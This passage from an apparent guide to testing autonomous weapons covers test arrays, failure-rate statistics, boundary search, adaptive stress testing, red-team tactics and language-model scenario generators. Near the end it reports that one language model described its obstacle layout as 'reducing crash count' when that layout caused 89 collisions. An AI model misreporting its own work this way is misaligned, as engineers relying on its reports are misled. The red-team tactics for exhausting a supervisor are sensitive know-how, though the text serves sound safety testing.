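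States have not settled the matter. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 conference. A test team can prepare for either outcome by recording, for every run, whether civilians were present, what the evidence showed and how long the weapon was active.

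## Choosing which combinations to run, and how many times

Seven variables with three conditions each give 3⁷, or 2,187, variants of the street with the apartment buildings. A simulator that takes ten seconds per run can run them all in about six hours, so a team with a good simulator may as well run every variant once. A range crew that takes twenty minutes per run would need a month, working day and night. With more variables, running every variant becomes impractical even in simulation. Fifteen variables with three conditions each give more than 14 million variants, which would take the same simulator four and a half years. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems counts the details of weather, terrain, clutter and threats separately, and estimates that a system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations.

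### One change at a time

The simplest plan has one baseline run with every variable favourable, and each other run changes one variable from that baseline. Each of the seven variables has two other conditions, so the plan takes 15 runs. If a changed run fails, the team knows which change caused the failure, and a commander can follow the report without statistics. The *AegisBench* study of drone detectors used the same layout.

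This plan never tests two degraded conditions together. In smoke alone, the weapon might lose sight of the rifle, alert its supervisor and hold fire, which is a pass. With a jammer but clear air, it might identify the man without help and stay within its limits, which is also a pass. With both smoke and a jammer, it would need an answer from a supervisor it cannot reach, and nobody has tested what it does then.

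Seven variables can be paired in 21 ways, and each pairing has nine possible pairs of conditions, so there are 189 pairs of conditions to cover. The 15 runs cover 105 of them. In the other 84, neither condition is favourable.

### An orthogonal array of 18 runs

An *orthogonal array* is a list of runs in which, for any two variables, every pair of conditions occurs equally often. The array below covers each of the 189 pairs twice in 18 runs. F stands for favourable, A for adverse and U for uncertain.

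| Run | Intelligence | Civilians | Structure | Visibility | Mobility | Interference | Protected sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| 2 | F | U | A | U | A | A | U |
| 3 | F | A | U | A | U | U | A |
| 4 | A | F | F | U | A | U | A |
| 5 | A | U | A | A | U | F | F |
| 6 | A | A | U | F | F | A | U |
| 7 | U | F | A | F | U | A | A |
| 8 | U | U | U | U | F | U | F |
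| 9 | U | A | F | A | A | F | U |
| 10 | F | F | U | A | A | A | F |
| 11 | F | U | F | F | U | U | U |
| 12 | F | A | A | U | F | F | A |
| 13 | A | F | A | A | F | U | U |
| 14 | A | U | U | F | A | F | A |
| 15 | A | A | F | U | U | A | F |
| 16 | U | F | U | U | U | F | U |
| 17 | U | U | F | A | F | A | A |
| 18 | U | A | A | F | A | U | F |

Each row is one variant. Runs 10 and 17 both have steady smoke and a jammer, shown by an A under visibility and interference, and they differ in all five other variables. If the weapon fails in both, the team should first suspect the combination of smoke and jamming. If it fails only in run 10, the team should also look at the moving defenders and the possible barricades.

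The array also gives a team more data for comparing failure rates from the same number of runs. Suppose the team can do 180 runs. If it changes one variable at a time and divides the runs equally among the 15 variants, each variant gets 12 runs, so the team estimates the effect of smoke by comparing 12 smoky runs with 12 clear ones. If it runs each row of the array ten times, it gets 60 runs in steady smoke and 60 in clear air, with the other conditions balanced between them. The same 180 runs also give comparisons of the same size for the other six variables.

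The array has too few rows to estimate the effect of every pair of variables separately. Its 18 rows give 18 average results. Estimating an overall average and two effects for each of the seven variables takes 15 of them, leaving three for the 84 possible pair effects. If smoke and jamming interact strongly, part of their combined effect may look like the effect of another variable. The team should therefore follow up a failed row by setting its degraded variables back to favourable one at a time, which takes four more runs for run 10.

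Testers can swap the labels "adverse" and "uncertain" throughout any column without upsetting the balance. The labels above are arranged so that no run has more than three adverse conditions. The array also has room for one more variable with two settings, such as the supervisor's workload. If the supervisor watches one screen in runs 1 to 9 and four screens in runs 10 to 18, each workload occurs three times with every condition of every other variable. The crew should then do the runs in random order. Otherwise the supervisor will have had nine runs of practice before the workload increases, which may hide the effect of the increase.

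### Covering arrays and the price of triples

A *covering array* has to include every pair only at least once, so it can be shorter. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, showed that 12 runs are enough for seven variables with three conditions each, and that no array can do it in fewer. That is three runs fewer than changing one variable at a time, and it covers all 189 pairs instead of 105. Their tables also give the cost of covering larger combinations:

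| Every combination of | Combinations to cover | Smallest array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 variables | 189 | 12 runs |
| 3 variables | 945 | 36 to 40 |
| 4 variables | 2,835 | 99 to 123 |
| 5 variables | 5,103 | 297 to 351 |
| 6 variables | 5,103 | 729 |
| 7 variables | 2,187 | 2,187 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is a proven minimum and the upper one is the size of the smallest array known when the tables appeared. The smallest possible size is unknown for most kinds of covering array, according to an introduction to the subject by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers rarely need to construct an array themselves, because NIST publishes a library of them for software testing.

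Adding a variable requires few extra runs. An eighth variable with three conditions triples the number of variants to 6,561, but the smallest array that covers every pair of conditions grows only from 12 runs to 13.

The 12-run array suits a team that needs a morning on the range for each run and mainly wants to know whether any pair of conditions causes a problem. It is less suitable for estimating effects. At least 126 of the 189 pairs occur only once, so a single spoiled run leaves some pairs untested. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) calls an array uniform if each condition occurs as close to equally often as the number of runs allows. A team with a choice of arrays should use a uniform one, because it gives the fairest comparison between conditions.

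Whether covering every pair of conditions is enough depends on the failure. In the earlier hazard analysis, the weapon mistook a resident for the gunman, which requires uncertain visibility, moving defenders and residents on the middle floors all at once. Run 2 of the 18-run array happens to combine these conditions, provided that the tester has put residents on the middle floors. No run combines gusting smoke and moving defenders with civilians on the lower floors. An array that covers all triples would include that combination, but would need about twice as many runs.

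### Do failures really involve so few conditions?

The case for testing only pairs or triples of conditions comes from ordinary software. In a 2004 paper, Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the standards institute, and two colleagues analysed failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. A single condition was enough in 29 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the product. One or two conditions accounted for 70 to 97 per cent, and up to three for 89 to 99 per cent. No failure in these four sets took more than six conditions to trigger.

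This may be because programmers write rules such as "if the link is down and the target is lost, hold fire", and few rules have more than two or three conditions. A mistake in such a rule shows up whenever its conditions occur together, so one run with that combination is often enough to find it.

A learned image classifier has no such rules for a tester to trigger. Its output depends on thousands of pixels, and whether it fails in smoke may depend on the colour of a coat, the angle of the sun and the frame of the window. These can all differ between two runs that both count as "steady smoke". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input and the very large number of parameters among the reasons testers cannot easily generalise from particular tests. The department's manual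 on operational testing includes combinatorial testing among the methods testers should use, but also warns that AI models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

Learned systems can also fail intermittently. If smoke and jamming together cause a failure one time in ten, the two runs that combine them in the 18-run array will both pass 81 per cent of the time, and the team will miss the fault even though the array covers that pair.

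The 2004 findings therefore apply best to the weapon's hand-written parts, such as its firing rules, its geographical limits and the code that alerts the supervisor. For the classifier, a covering array is a sensible minimum. The team should run each row many times and change the coats, walls and light at random between repetitions.

### Removing impossible combinations

Some rows of an array may describe impossible situations. Runs 11 and 15 combine a favourable structure, in which Alpha knows the layouts of the buildings, with uncertain mobility, in which Alpha does not know the routes between the buildings. A team might reasonably decide that anyone who knows the layouts also knows where the connecting doors are, and it would then have to drop both runs.

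The loss is small in this case because runs 11 and 15 have no other conditions in common. The remaining 16 runs still cover the other 188 pairs at least once, though no longer in perfect balance. Dropping a row from the 12-run array would lose more pairs, since on average at least ten of the pairs in each row occur nowhere else. Giving the list of forbidden combinations to the software that generates the array is better, because the software can then build around them. Published tables don't help with this. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) explains that the standard tables list only arrays in which every variable has the same number of conditions. They don't allow for forbidden combinations, which are common in practice. Their maintainer has retired, and the tables were discontinued in 2025, though archived copies survive.

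Teams should be careful about ruling out a combination as impossible. Video that clearly shows the command post can occur together with thick smoke over the street if the video is ten minutes old and the smoke arrived five minutes ago. A combination can also occur even if the rules forbid using the weapon in it. For example, the rules may forbid firing when visibility is below 50 metres, but smoke can still drift in after someone has switched the weapon on. Testers need that variant to find out whether the weapon stops.

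### Why one uncertain condition needs several runs

In an array, "uncertain" is a single setting, but it stands for several possible situations. In run 8, the command post may be in any of three buildings, the middle floors may be empty or occupied, and there may or may not be barricades, so that one row covers 12 situations. If the team also allows two possibilities each for the routes between the buildings and for the people next door, the 18 rows expand to 94 situations. Repeating runs to allow for different gusts of smoke or interruptions in the radio link would add more runs.

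Few teams could run all 94 on a range. A reasonable compromise is to run both versions of the middle floors, empty and occupied, whenever the condition for civilians is uncertain, because a mistake there does the most harm. This adds six runs, for a total of 24. For the other unknowns, the tester can choose the true situation at random in each run and record it.

Scenarios with gusts or radio outages need more runs, because the harm may depend on timing. If the weapon makes a serious mistake in one gust sequence out of ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Testers need 29 runs, each with a new random gust sequence, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

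### The trouble with the all-adverse variant

Passing the worst case, with all seven variables adverse, doesn't show that a weapon will pass the other variants, although many people's first instinct is to assume it does. In smoke that hides everything beyond 40 metres, the weapon can't detect the windows, so it should hold fire from the first second. It could therefore pass despite serious faults in both detecting the civilians at the entrances and following a gunman from one floor to another, because the test never reaches the point where it would need to do either.

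A failure is not much more informative. If the weapon fires when it shouldn't, the cause could be any of the seven conditions or any combination of them, which makes 127 possibilities. The Department of Defense guidebook warns about tests with a foregone conclusion, and that warning applies here because the team could often have predicted the result.

The variant in which every condition is adverse is worth running a few times to test the weapon's final safeguards. These runs check whether it holds fire and whether it responds sensibly when its alert cannot get through. If it fails, the team can restore one condition at a time to find out which ones matter. A workshop has less need to start at the extreme, since it can add complications step by step, as Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend.

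### Filling the space between the conditions

Smoke density, jammer distance and the length of a navigation outage are continuous variables. An array that uses only two smoke densities will miss a fault that appears only between them, such as the classifier's misplaced confidence in thin smoke. *Space-filling designs* instead spread the runs across the whole range of each variable.

A common sampling method is the Latin hypercube. For 20 runs, the team divides each variable's range into 20 equal slices and chooses values so that each slice gets exactly one run. The runs then include 20 different smoke densities and 20 different jammer distances. A full grid of those values would take 400 runs.

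If a fault occurs throughout a band covering a tenth of the smoke range, regardless of the other variables, at least one of the 20 runs will fall inside that band. Twenty values chosen independently at random would all miss it about 12 per cent of the time. There is no such guarantee when a fault requires two variables to be in narrow bands at once. If each band covers a tenth of its range, all 20 runs will miss the overlap about 80 per cent of the time.

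The team also has to decide which measure of the smoke to divide into equal slices. Suppose visibility ranges from 40 to 300 metres and the window is 100 metres away. With equal slices of visibility, just under a quarter of the runs have smoke too thick for an observer to see a dark figure at the window. With equal slices of the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly smoke removes light, the share is about 70 per cent, so the camera sees almost nothing in most runs. Equal slices of visibility are the better choice here because the team expects the interesting mistakes in thinner smoke.

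Space-filling designs suit simulations particularly well. A simulator without random elements gives the same result whenever engineers repeat a run, so they always learn more by testing a new point. They can fit a simpler formula, called a surrogate model, to the results and use it to predict the outcomes of runs they have not done. The guidebook advises checking these predictions against real-world data, since a formula can fit the simulated results closely and still predict badly.

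### Letting early results choose later runs

In a *sequential design*, a team does a first batch of runs, then uses the results to choose the next batch where it expects to learn the most. The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap simulations of one component, such as the target detector and its camera. These show roughly where performance begins to fail, and the team saves its expensive, realistic tests for conditions near that point.

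Information theory gives a rough measure of the benefit of choosing runs near the boundary between passing and failing. A run with an even chance of failing yields one bit of information. A run with a 1 or 99 per cent chance of failing yields 0.08 bits on average. By this measure, one run near the boundary yields as much information as about twelve runs whose result is almost certain.

Suppose simulated runs suggest that the detector starts to miss people when visibility falls below about 90 metres. The range crew might test at 70, 90 and 110 metres and skip 40 and 300. If the real detector already fails at 110 metres, a team following the guidebook would first suspect a fault in the simulation, perhaps smoke that was too smooth. The team should correct the model, repeat the large batch of simulated runs and look for the boundary again.

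One quick way to find the boundary is to keep halving the interval between a pass and a failure. If the weapon passes at 300 metres and fails at 40, the next run is at 170 metres, and after eight halvings the team knows the boundary to within about a metre. This method assumes that there is only one boundary and that the weapon always behaves the same way on each side of it. If the detector fails in thin smoke but the weapon safely holds fire in thick smoke, there are at least two boundaries, and halving could miss the dangerous region between them, so a space-filling batch should come first. Software can also choose each next run, which leads to automated searches for failures.

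A team can't estimate how often the weapon fails in use from runs it chose because it expected trouble. If 30 of 60 runs near the boundary fail, the failure rate in use is not necessarily 50 per cent. The team needs a separate set of runs to estimate that rate.

### How many runs without a failure?

Suppose the weapon fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs all pass is:

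*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of 59 passes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A weapon that fails 5 per cent of the time or more would rarely get through 59 runs without a failure. Statisticians therefore say that 59 passes in a row support a failure rate below 5 per cent *at 95 per cent confidence*. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 5 per cent, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the runs.

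| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The number of failure-free runs needed to show that a failure rate is below a given level is roughly three divided by that level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 such runs, too many for almost any live trial. Ten failure-free runs, which might take a full day on the range, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25 per cent.

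The team has to set the number of runs and how many failures to allow before testing starts. Almost any weapon will eventually pass 59 runs in a row if the team keeps testing until it does. If engineers change the software after a failure, as they did overnight in the Alaska drone trial, the count restarts at zero.

The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one gust sequence 59 times in a simulator without random elements gives no more evidence than one run. Fifty-nine live runs on one afternoon, with the same wind and the same supervisor, give more evidence than one run but probably much less than 59 independent runs.

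### Failure rates in tests and in use

The figures in the table hold only if the runs are a random sample of the conditions the weapon would meet in real use. Testers choose the rows of an array so that every pair of conditions occurs. Each condition then appears in a third of the rows, which is unlikely to match how often it occurs on a real street. Fifty-nine passes spread over such rows therefore do not show that the weapon will fail less than 5 per cent of the time in service.

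An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the weapon fails in 0.5 per cent of runs in clear air, 4 per cent in thin smoke and 30 per cent in thick smoke with jamming. If 80 per cent of missions in service take place in clear air, 15 per cent in thin smoke and 5 per cent in thick smoke with jamming, the failure rate in service is 2.5 per cent. A test that divides its runs equally among the three situations would give a rate of 11.5 per cent, and a test in clear air alone would give 0.5 per cent.

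The team can fix this by estimating the failure rate separately in each situation and weighting it by how often that situation occurs. Weather records can supply some of the weights, but they can't be used to predict how often an enemy will burn tyres and switch on a jammer, which the enemy will do more often after noticing that it works. If thick smoke with jamming rises from 5 to 50 per cent of missions, leaving 40 per cent in clear air and 10 per cent in thin smoke, the overall failure rate rises from 2.5 to nearly 16 per cent without any change in the weapon. The team should report the rate for each situation alongside any overall figure, so that a commander can apply new weights when the enemy's habits change.

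Testers can also make a claim about a single variant. If they fix its conditions and let the gusts, outages, clothing and movements vary realistically, 59 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in that variant is below 5 per cent. This takes 1,062 runs for all 18 rows, and about 129,000 for all 2,187 variants. But 1,062 runs are too few for a claim about all 18 rows together, because each row's claim has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all 18 claims at once, testers need 115 clean runs per row, or 2,070 in total.

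Estimating the failure rate requires clean runs in easy conditions, although each one reveals very little about where the boundary between success and failure lies. A team should therefore split its budget between runs to find failures, concentrated near that boundary, and runs to estimate the failure rate, chosen to resemble real use. It should label every run with its purpose beforehand so that nobody later combines the two sets.

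## Searching for the conditions under which the system fails

In an array or a space-filling design, the team chooses every run before it sees any results. That works for failures that somebody partly expects, but others depend on a chain of events that nobody would think to write down. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes one such failure in a simulated underwater vehicle that had to survey three areas, surface in a given zone during a set time window to transmit data, and return home. With a slightly longer window, the vehicle wasted fuel trying to get past barriers, left its mission unfinished and came home safely. When the window was slightly shorter, it left for the transmission zone earlier and saved enough fuel to finish the surveys. It then got stuck between the barriers and a forbidden zone, and as its fuel ran low, its safety rules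 sent it straight through the forbidden zone.

Search software found a pair of runs, among several hundred thousand, in which a tighter deadline made the mission succeed and the vehicle break a safety rule. Few people would have predicted this. A tester could easily have listed "short transmission window" as an adverse condition, but would have expected it to cause a missed deadline.

Automated searches still cannot find a variable that nobody has identified, because they can vary only what engineers have given them to vary.

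### Random variation

The simplest search is to let software choose the settings at random. In *domain randomisation*, the software draws a new value for every setting before each run, including smoke density, the sun's angle, the colour of people's coats, camera noise and radio link delay. The Department of Defense guidebook lists an automatic form of this among its methods for planning tests. This form typically widens the ranges as the system improves, so that the runs get harder.

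Random variation covers ordinary mixtures of conditions well. It will soon expose software that has learned to rely on an incidental feature of its training images, such as one shade of brick. If the conditions vary over similar ranges and occur about as often as in real use, the team can also estimate a failure rate. But developers use the same technique to train their systems, so testers need a generator that the developers have not seen.

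Random variation seldom finds rare failures because it spreads runs across the conditions in proportion to the size of each region. Suppose the weapon in the street mistakes a resident for the gunman only when the smoke density, the length of the gust and the moment the resident arrives each fall within a particular twentieth of their range. That happens in one random run in 8,000. The team needs about 24,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, which takes nearly three days on a simulator at ten seconds per run. If the failure depends on five such conditions instead of three, the runs take about three years.

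### Boundary search

Boundary search is a sequential design in which software chooses the later runs. The *Range Adversarial Planning Tool*, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for the Pentagon's test ranges, looks for *performance boundaries*, the places where a small change in the conditions causes a large change in the outcome. The tool works in five steps:

1. Engineers list the settings to vary, with their ranges, and the scores to record.
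2. The software simulates a first batch of runs spread across the ranges.
3. It fits a surrogate model, which predicts the score for settings it has not tried.
4. It chooses new settings where the predicted score changes fastest and where it has done few runs, simulates them, updates the model and repeats.
5. It groups the runs by outcome and picks out pairs that have nearly the same settings but different outcomes.

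The fourth step needs a rule for weighing the two aims against each other. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, multiply them:

*I(x) = (slope at x)^a × (uncertainty at x)^b*

For each run, the software picks the settings with the highest weighted combination of slope and uncertainty. The slope is how steeply the predicted score changes at those settings, and the uncertainty grows with distance from earlier runs. The engineers choose the weights. If they ignored the slope, the runs would be spread evenly, and if they ignored the uncertainty, the software would keep returning to the first boundary it found.

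In the street scenario, the settings might be smoke density and jammer distance, and the score might record whether the weapon fired at a resident. After the first batch of runs, the model might predict a sharp change in the score at a visibility of around 90 metres when the jammer is close. Most of the next runs would use settings near that point, and a few would use combinations far from any already tested.

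The 2017 version used a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which becomes slow with many runs. A later version instead measures how much the scores of the nearest completed runs differ and how far away those runs are. Mullins tested it on artificial functions with known boundaries, comparing how many samples it and a design with evenly spread samples each needed to cover 90 per cent of the boundary.

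| Test function | Even spread | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, with slopes as well as cliffs | 800 | 700 |
| Two variables, sharp boundaries only | 1,100 | 500 |
| Three variables, sharp boundaries only | 26,200 | 12,100 |

The search halves the work when the boundaries are sharp but saves little when they are not. With both methods, going from two variables to three multiplied the number of samples by about 24.

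The search also soon became no better than an even spread of runs when Mullins added inputs that had no effect on the score. Weighting each input by its estimated influence mostly fixed this. Mullins then gave the improved search and the even spread a million runs each of the underwater vehicle with 18 settings, including start time, obstacle positions and the transmission window. On average, the search's runs were about 10 per cent closer to a boundary, and it gave the less common kinds of boundary at least 50 per cent more samples. These gains were modest, and with so many settings, even runs that counted as close neighbours could differ by 27 minutes in start time or 150 metres in a barrier's position.

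#### When the same run gives different results

Boundary search depends on the outcome changing because the settings changed. If chance decides the outcome, the search responds to random variation instead. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, blurred the boundaries of an artificial function by increasing amounts. The search gradually lost its advantage, and once all the outcomes overlapped, its samples were distributed no differently from an even spread.

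They found that recording a measurement instead of a pass or fail partly solved the problem. The simulated vehicle's position estimate drifted, so in repeated runs of one scenario the vehicle sometimes clipped a forbidden zone and sometimes just missed it, though it took almost the same route each time. These runs looked like different behaviours when scored as pass or fail, but alike when scored by the distance to the waypoint and the recovery point. With the distance scores, the boundaries between real changes of plan also stayed in the same place even when the drift was severe. For the weapon in the street, testers could record the software's confidence that the figure was the gunman, as well as whether the weapon fired.

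#### The sea trial at Keyport

In November 2017 the laboratory took its results to the US Navy's range at Keyport, with a small torpedo-shaped vehicle and time for 24 runs. It had generated 150,000 simulated scenarios, of which about 123,000 were valid and ran to the end. From these it chose five pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. It then simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. These showed that most of the chosen scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated, and that some were next to boundaries it had missed.

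At sea, the tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated one. One pair of scenarios still went as predicted, with the vehicle failing to abandon a waypoint too close to a forbidden zone and entering the zone. A second pair also matched the simulation, though the weather allowed only one run of each scenario. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In the other two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary, and the difference appeared only after the team changed the battery level or the transmission window.

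Mullins counts the trial as a success because the team had foreseen all of these behaviours in the main search or the extra runs. But the boundaries had moved in the water, so a range crew should not rely on their exact positions and should choose pairs that lie some way apart. The trial was easy in other respects. No adversary took part, despite the tool's name. The vehicle had no sonar for detecting obstacles, so the team marked forbidden zones on a map and simulated the sonar. The laboratory had written the vehicle's decision software, and in the earlier simulation study had made it deliberately poor so that there would be boundaries to find.

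The tool checks plausibility only through the ranges engineers set and a filter for impossible layouts, such as an obstacle on top of the recovery point. It doesn't estimate how often the conditions at a boundary would occur.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures depend on the order of events as well as on the settings at the start. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, treats a run as a game against the system under test. At each step the search software chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a noisy reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. The system responds, and the game continues until the system fails or time runs out. The goal is the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

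*maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in E*

Here *x_t* is the disturbance at step *t*, *s_t* is the situation then, *p* is the probability of that disturbance in that situation, and *E* is the set of failures, such as all outcomes in which the weapon fires at a resident. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

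The software plays badly at first and improves with practice. It gains points for likely disturbances and loses many if the run ends without a failure. It loses fewer after a near miss, which guides it towards failures. In the street example, a near miss might be a run in which the weapon's confidence almost reached its firing threshold.

Without the probabilities, every failure scores the same, and the search returns whichever it finds first, which is often absurdly unlikely. Suppose smoke hides the window in 30 per cent of seconds, and a resident steps up to it in 2 per cent of seconds, all independently. Four seconds of smoke followed by a resident has a probability of 0.3⁴ × 0.02, or about one in 6,000. Now suppose the camera produces a false image of a rifle in one second out of a thousand. Ten such seconds in a row would also make the weapon fire, but the probability is one in 10³⁰.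 The natural logarithms are about −9 and −69, so the first sequence scores much higher. A search that ignored probability could return the second, from which the engineers would learn only that the weapon is dangerous when its camera repeatedly produces false images.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, disturbing the random elements of the car's surroundings until the car has a collision. The study compares two ways of choosing the disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible choices and explores the promising branches further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose. The neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur and needed fewer calls to the simulator.

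The result depends on the probability model. If engineers think long gusts are rarer than they are, the search will rank dangerous sequences with long gusts too low. The probability of the top-ranked sequence is not the failure rate, because many other sequences may lead to the same failure. If the most likely failure is minor, testers can narrow *E*, for example to runs in which the weapon kills somebody, and search again.

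### A search trained on past stress tests

Collisions are relatively easy to cause in a simulation of one car, but much harder in a system that corrects its own mistakes. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines unmanned traffic management, the software that coordinates many drones in shared airspace. Several of the researchers work for or were interns at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The software usually recovers from trouble, so nearly all the records show safe flights, and the remaining failures tend to come from subtle interactions between drones.

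They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on records of earlier stress tests from seven regions. It takes the recent state of every drone as input and predicts which disturbance to which drone is likely to cause trouble. A second module, the *action sampler*, removes disturbances that are impossible at that moment and shifts the choice towards a mix that experts prefer. The simulator then applies the disturbance, and the cycle repeats.

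In more than 700 hours of simulation across two regions outside the training data, the larger of two models scored 50.5 on the study's measure of dangerous scenarios found, the smaller scored 17.6, and expert-guided testing scored 5.8. The headline figure of an eightfold improvement compares the larger model with expert-guided testing on this measure. On the corresponding measure of faults, the larger model scored 7.6 and expert-guided testing scored less than 1.

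The last comparison favours the model. Tang and colleagues explain that engineers had already used the older methods to find and fix bugs, so those methods had little left to find. A fairer test would start both on the same version, before any bugs had been fixed. The result still matters because the model found new faults after the established tests had stopped finding any.

The larger model's advantage apparently came from keeping the system under pressure for much longer. All the methods chose immediately hazardous disturbances at about the same rate, roughly 2 per cent of the moments when they could act. In one region, two of the four categories of disturbance made up 78 per cent of the larger model's choices, so it may have missed faults that depend on the other two.

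The action sampler establishes only that a disturbance is possible, which is a weaker test than the one in adaptive stress testing. The scoring rewards dangerous sequences but ignores how often they would occur, so someone still has to separate the likely cases from the very unlikely ones.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can work from a written description of a mission, so a team does not have to quantify everything before it starts. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, April 2026) proposes a design in which language models draft a scenario, translate it into commands for a particular simulator, read the resulting logs and suggest what to try next. In the paper's example, a drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses its target near dense foliage when gusts coincide with poor satellite navigation. The model would then propose runs with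 stronger gusts, a different path for the missing person or an earlier loss of navigation.

This is a plan for a system, with no experimental results. Practitioners interviewed by Agrawal and colleagues thought this kind of automation could cut validation effort by 50 to 80 per cent, but that estimate is untested. In the design, developers check whether each scenario the model proposes is plausible. The model must also tie each explanation of a failure to particular moments in the log, because language models can confidently explain events that did not happen.

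In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), Hodge, Paterson and Alexander built and tested a program on a laptop that used the results of each test to guide the next scenario. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order in a round room without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote layouts of tiles and obstacles, a second criticised them, and the first revised them. The simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot completed the task in 45 runs or fewer, hit obstacles more than 24 times or visited less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program requested similar layouts. Otherwise it requested layouts that differed from the recent ones.

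Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the language model's layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80 per cent of its runs on the random layouts and a smaller share on the language model's. It scored better on a typical layout from the language model than on a typical random one, but it scored very badly on more of the language model's layouts. In one of the worst, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs and failed to finish 22 of them.

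The study compares the language model with random generation, which is easy to outperform, but not with boundary search or adaptive stress testing. It therefore doesn't show whether the model searches better than these much older methods.

To keep the layouts plausible, the prompts include written rules about the room and the robot, the second model looks for violations, and an ordinary program checks the format and data types. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room, the model produced obstacles larger than the permitted maximum, and when they removed the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. These checks establish that a layout obeys the rules of the room, but not that it would ever occur in practice.

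The written descriptions need checking too. According to the description of the layout with 89 collisions, the model had thinned out the obstacles near the start, "improving reliability and reducing crash count". Hodge and colleagues use such descriptions to identify what triggers a failure, which makes the reports easy to read. But an engineer who relied on this one without looking at the layout would be misled.

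Military scenarios are harder to check because they involve terrain, units and plans. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft parts of a fictional operation for training US Army officers. When they described the map in words, the models confused directions and misread the positions of units. Simplified pictures of only the relevant features worked better. They also sorted the tasks by how much human involvement each needs. The model may put finished plans into standard military language by itself, but an expert has to check where it places units over time, and people make the creative decisions, with the model offering options. A test team could divide the work the same way, with a person responsible for the enemy's intentions and the expected behaviour. However, the scenarios are meant for training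 people, and the project has not shown that they would expose faults in a weapon.

### Red teams

A *red team* is a group of people who play the enemy and try to make the system fail. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants test ranges to support red teams. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* states that ranges should emulate the current and future capabilities and tactics of both sides.

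Suppose a red team first burns tyres in the street. The weapon correctly holds fire, and the team notices. The team then keeps the smoke thin and patchy so that the weapon alerts its supervisor every few seconds. After twenty alerts, the supervisor starts confirming targets with barely a glance. The next day, the team works out where the weapon's permitted area ends and fires from the first window beyond it.

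The weapon follows its rules each time, and the opponent exploits them. A fixed list of test conditions would probably miss this, because its author chose the conditions before seeing how the weapon behaves. A red team chooses each move after watching the weapon's response to the last one. It can also do things the simulation has no setting for, such as wearing down a supervisor.

Red teams are slow, and their results depend on their members' skill and knowledge. A good team might try thirty ideas in a week, and if none of them works, that is weak evidence that the weapon is safe. A team with access to the source code may find tricks that no enemy could discover, while a team that has never seen the weapon may miss what an enemy would learn from a captured one. It makes sense to run both kinds and report their results separately.

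People and software can then divide the work. Once the red team has thought of firing from just outside the permitted area, engineers can add the gunman's position to the simulation as a new variable and run a boundary search to find how far outside he has to be for the system to fail.

### An enemy who does not follow the odds

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from civilian systems: a car at a crossing, drones in managed airspace and a robot in a room. The underwater vehicle is a naval system, but the difficulties it faced were tides, fuel and forbidden zones. None of these experiments had an opponent who watched the system and changed tactics.

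Adaptive stress testing is most exposed to this problem because it ranks failures by probability. Suppose past records show that the supervisor's radio link is jammed in one second out of a hundred. If each second is independent, four seconds of jamming have a probability of one in 100 million, and the search will rank any failure that requires them near the bottom. But an enemy can time its jamming to match the smoke, so the past frequency is a poor guide to the danger.

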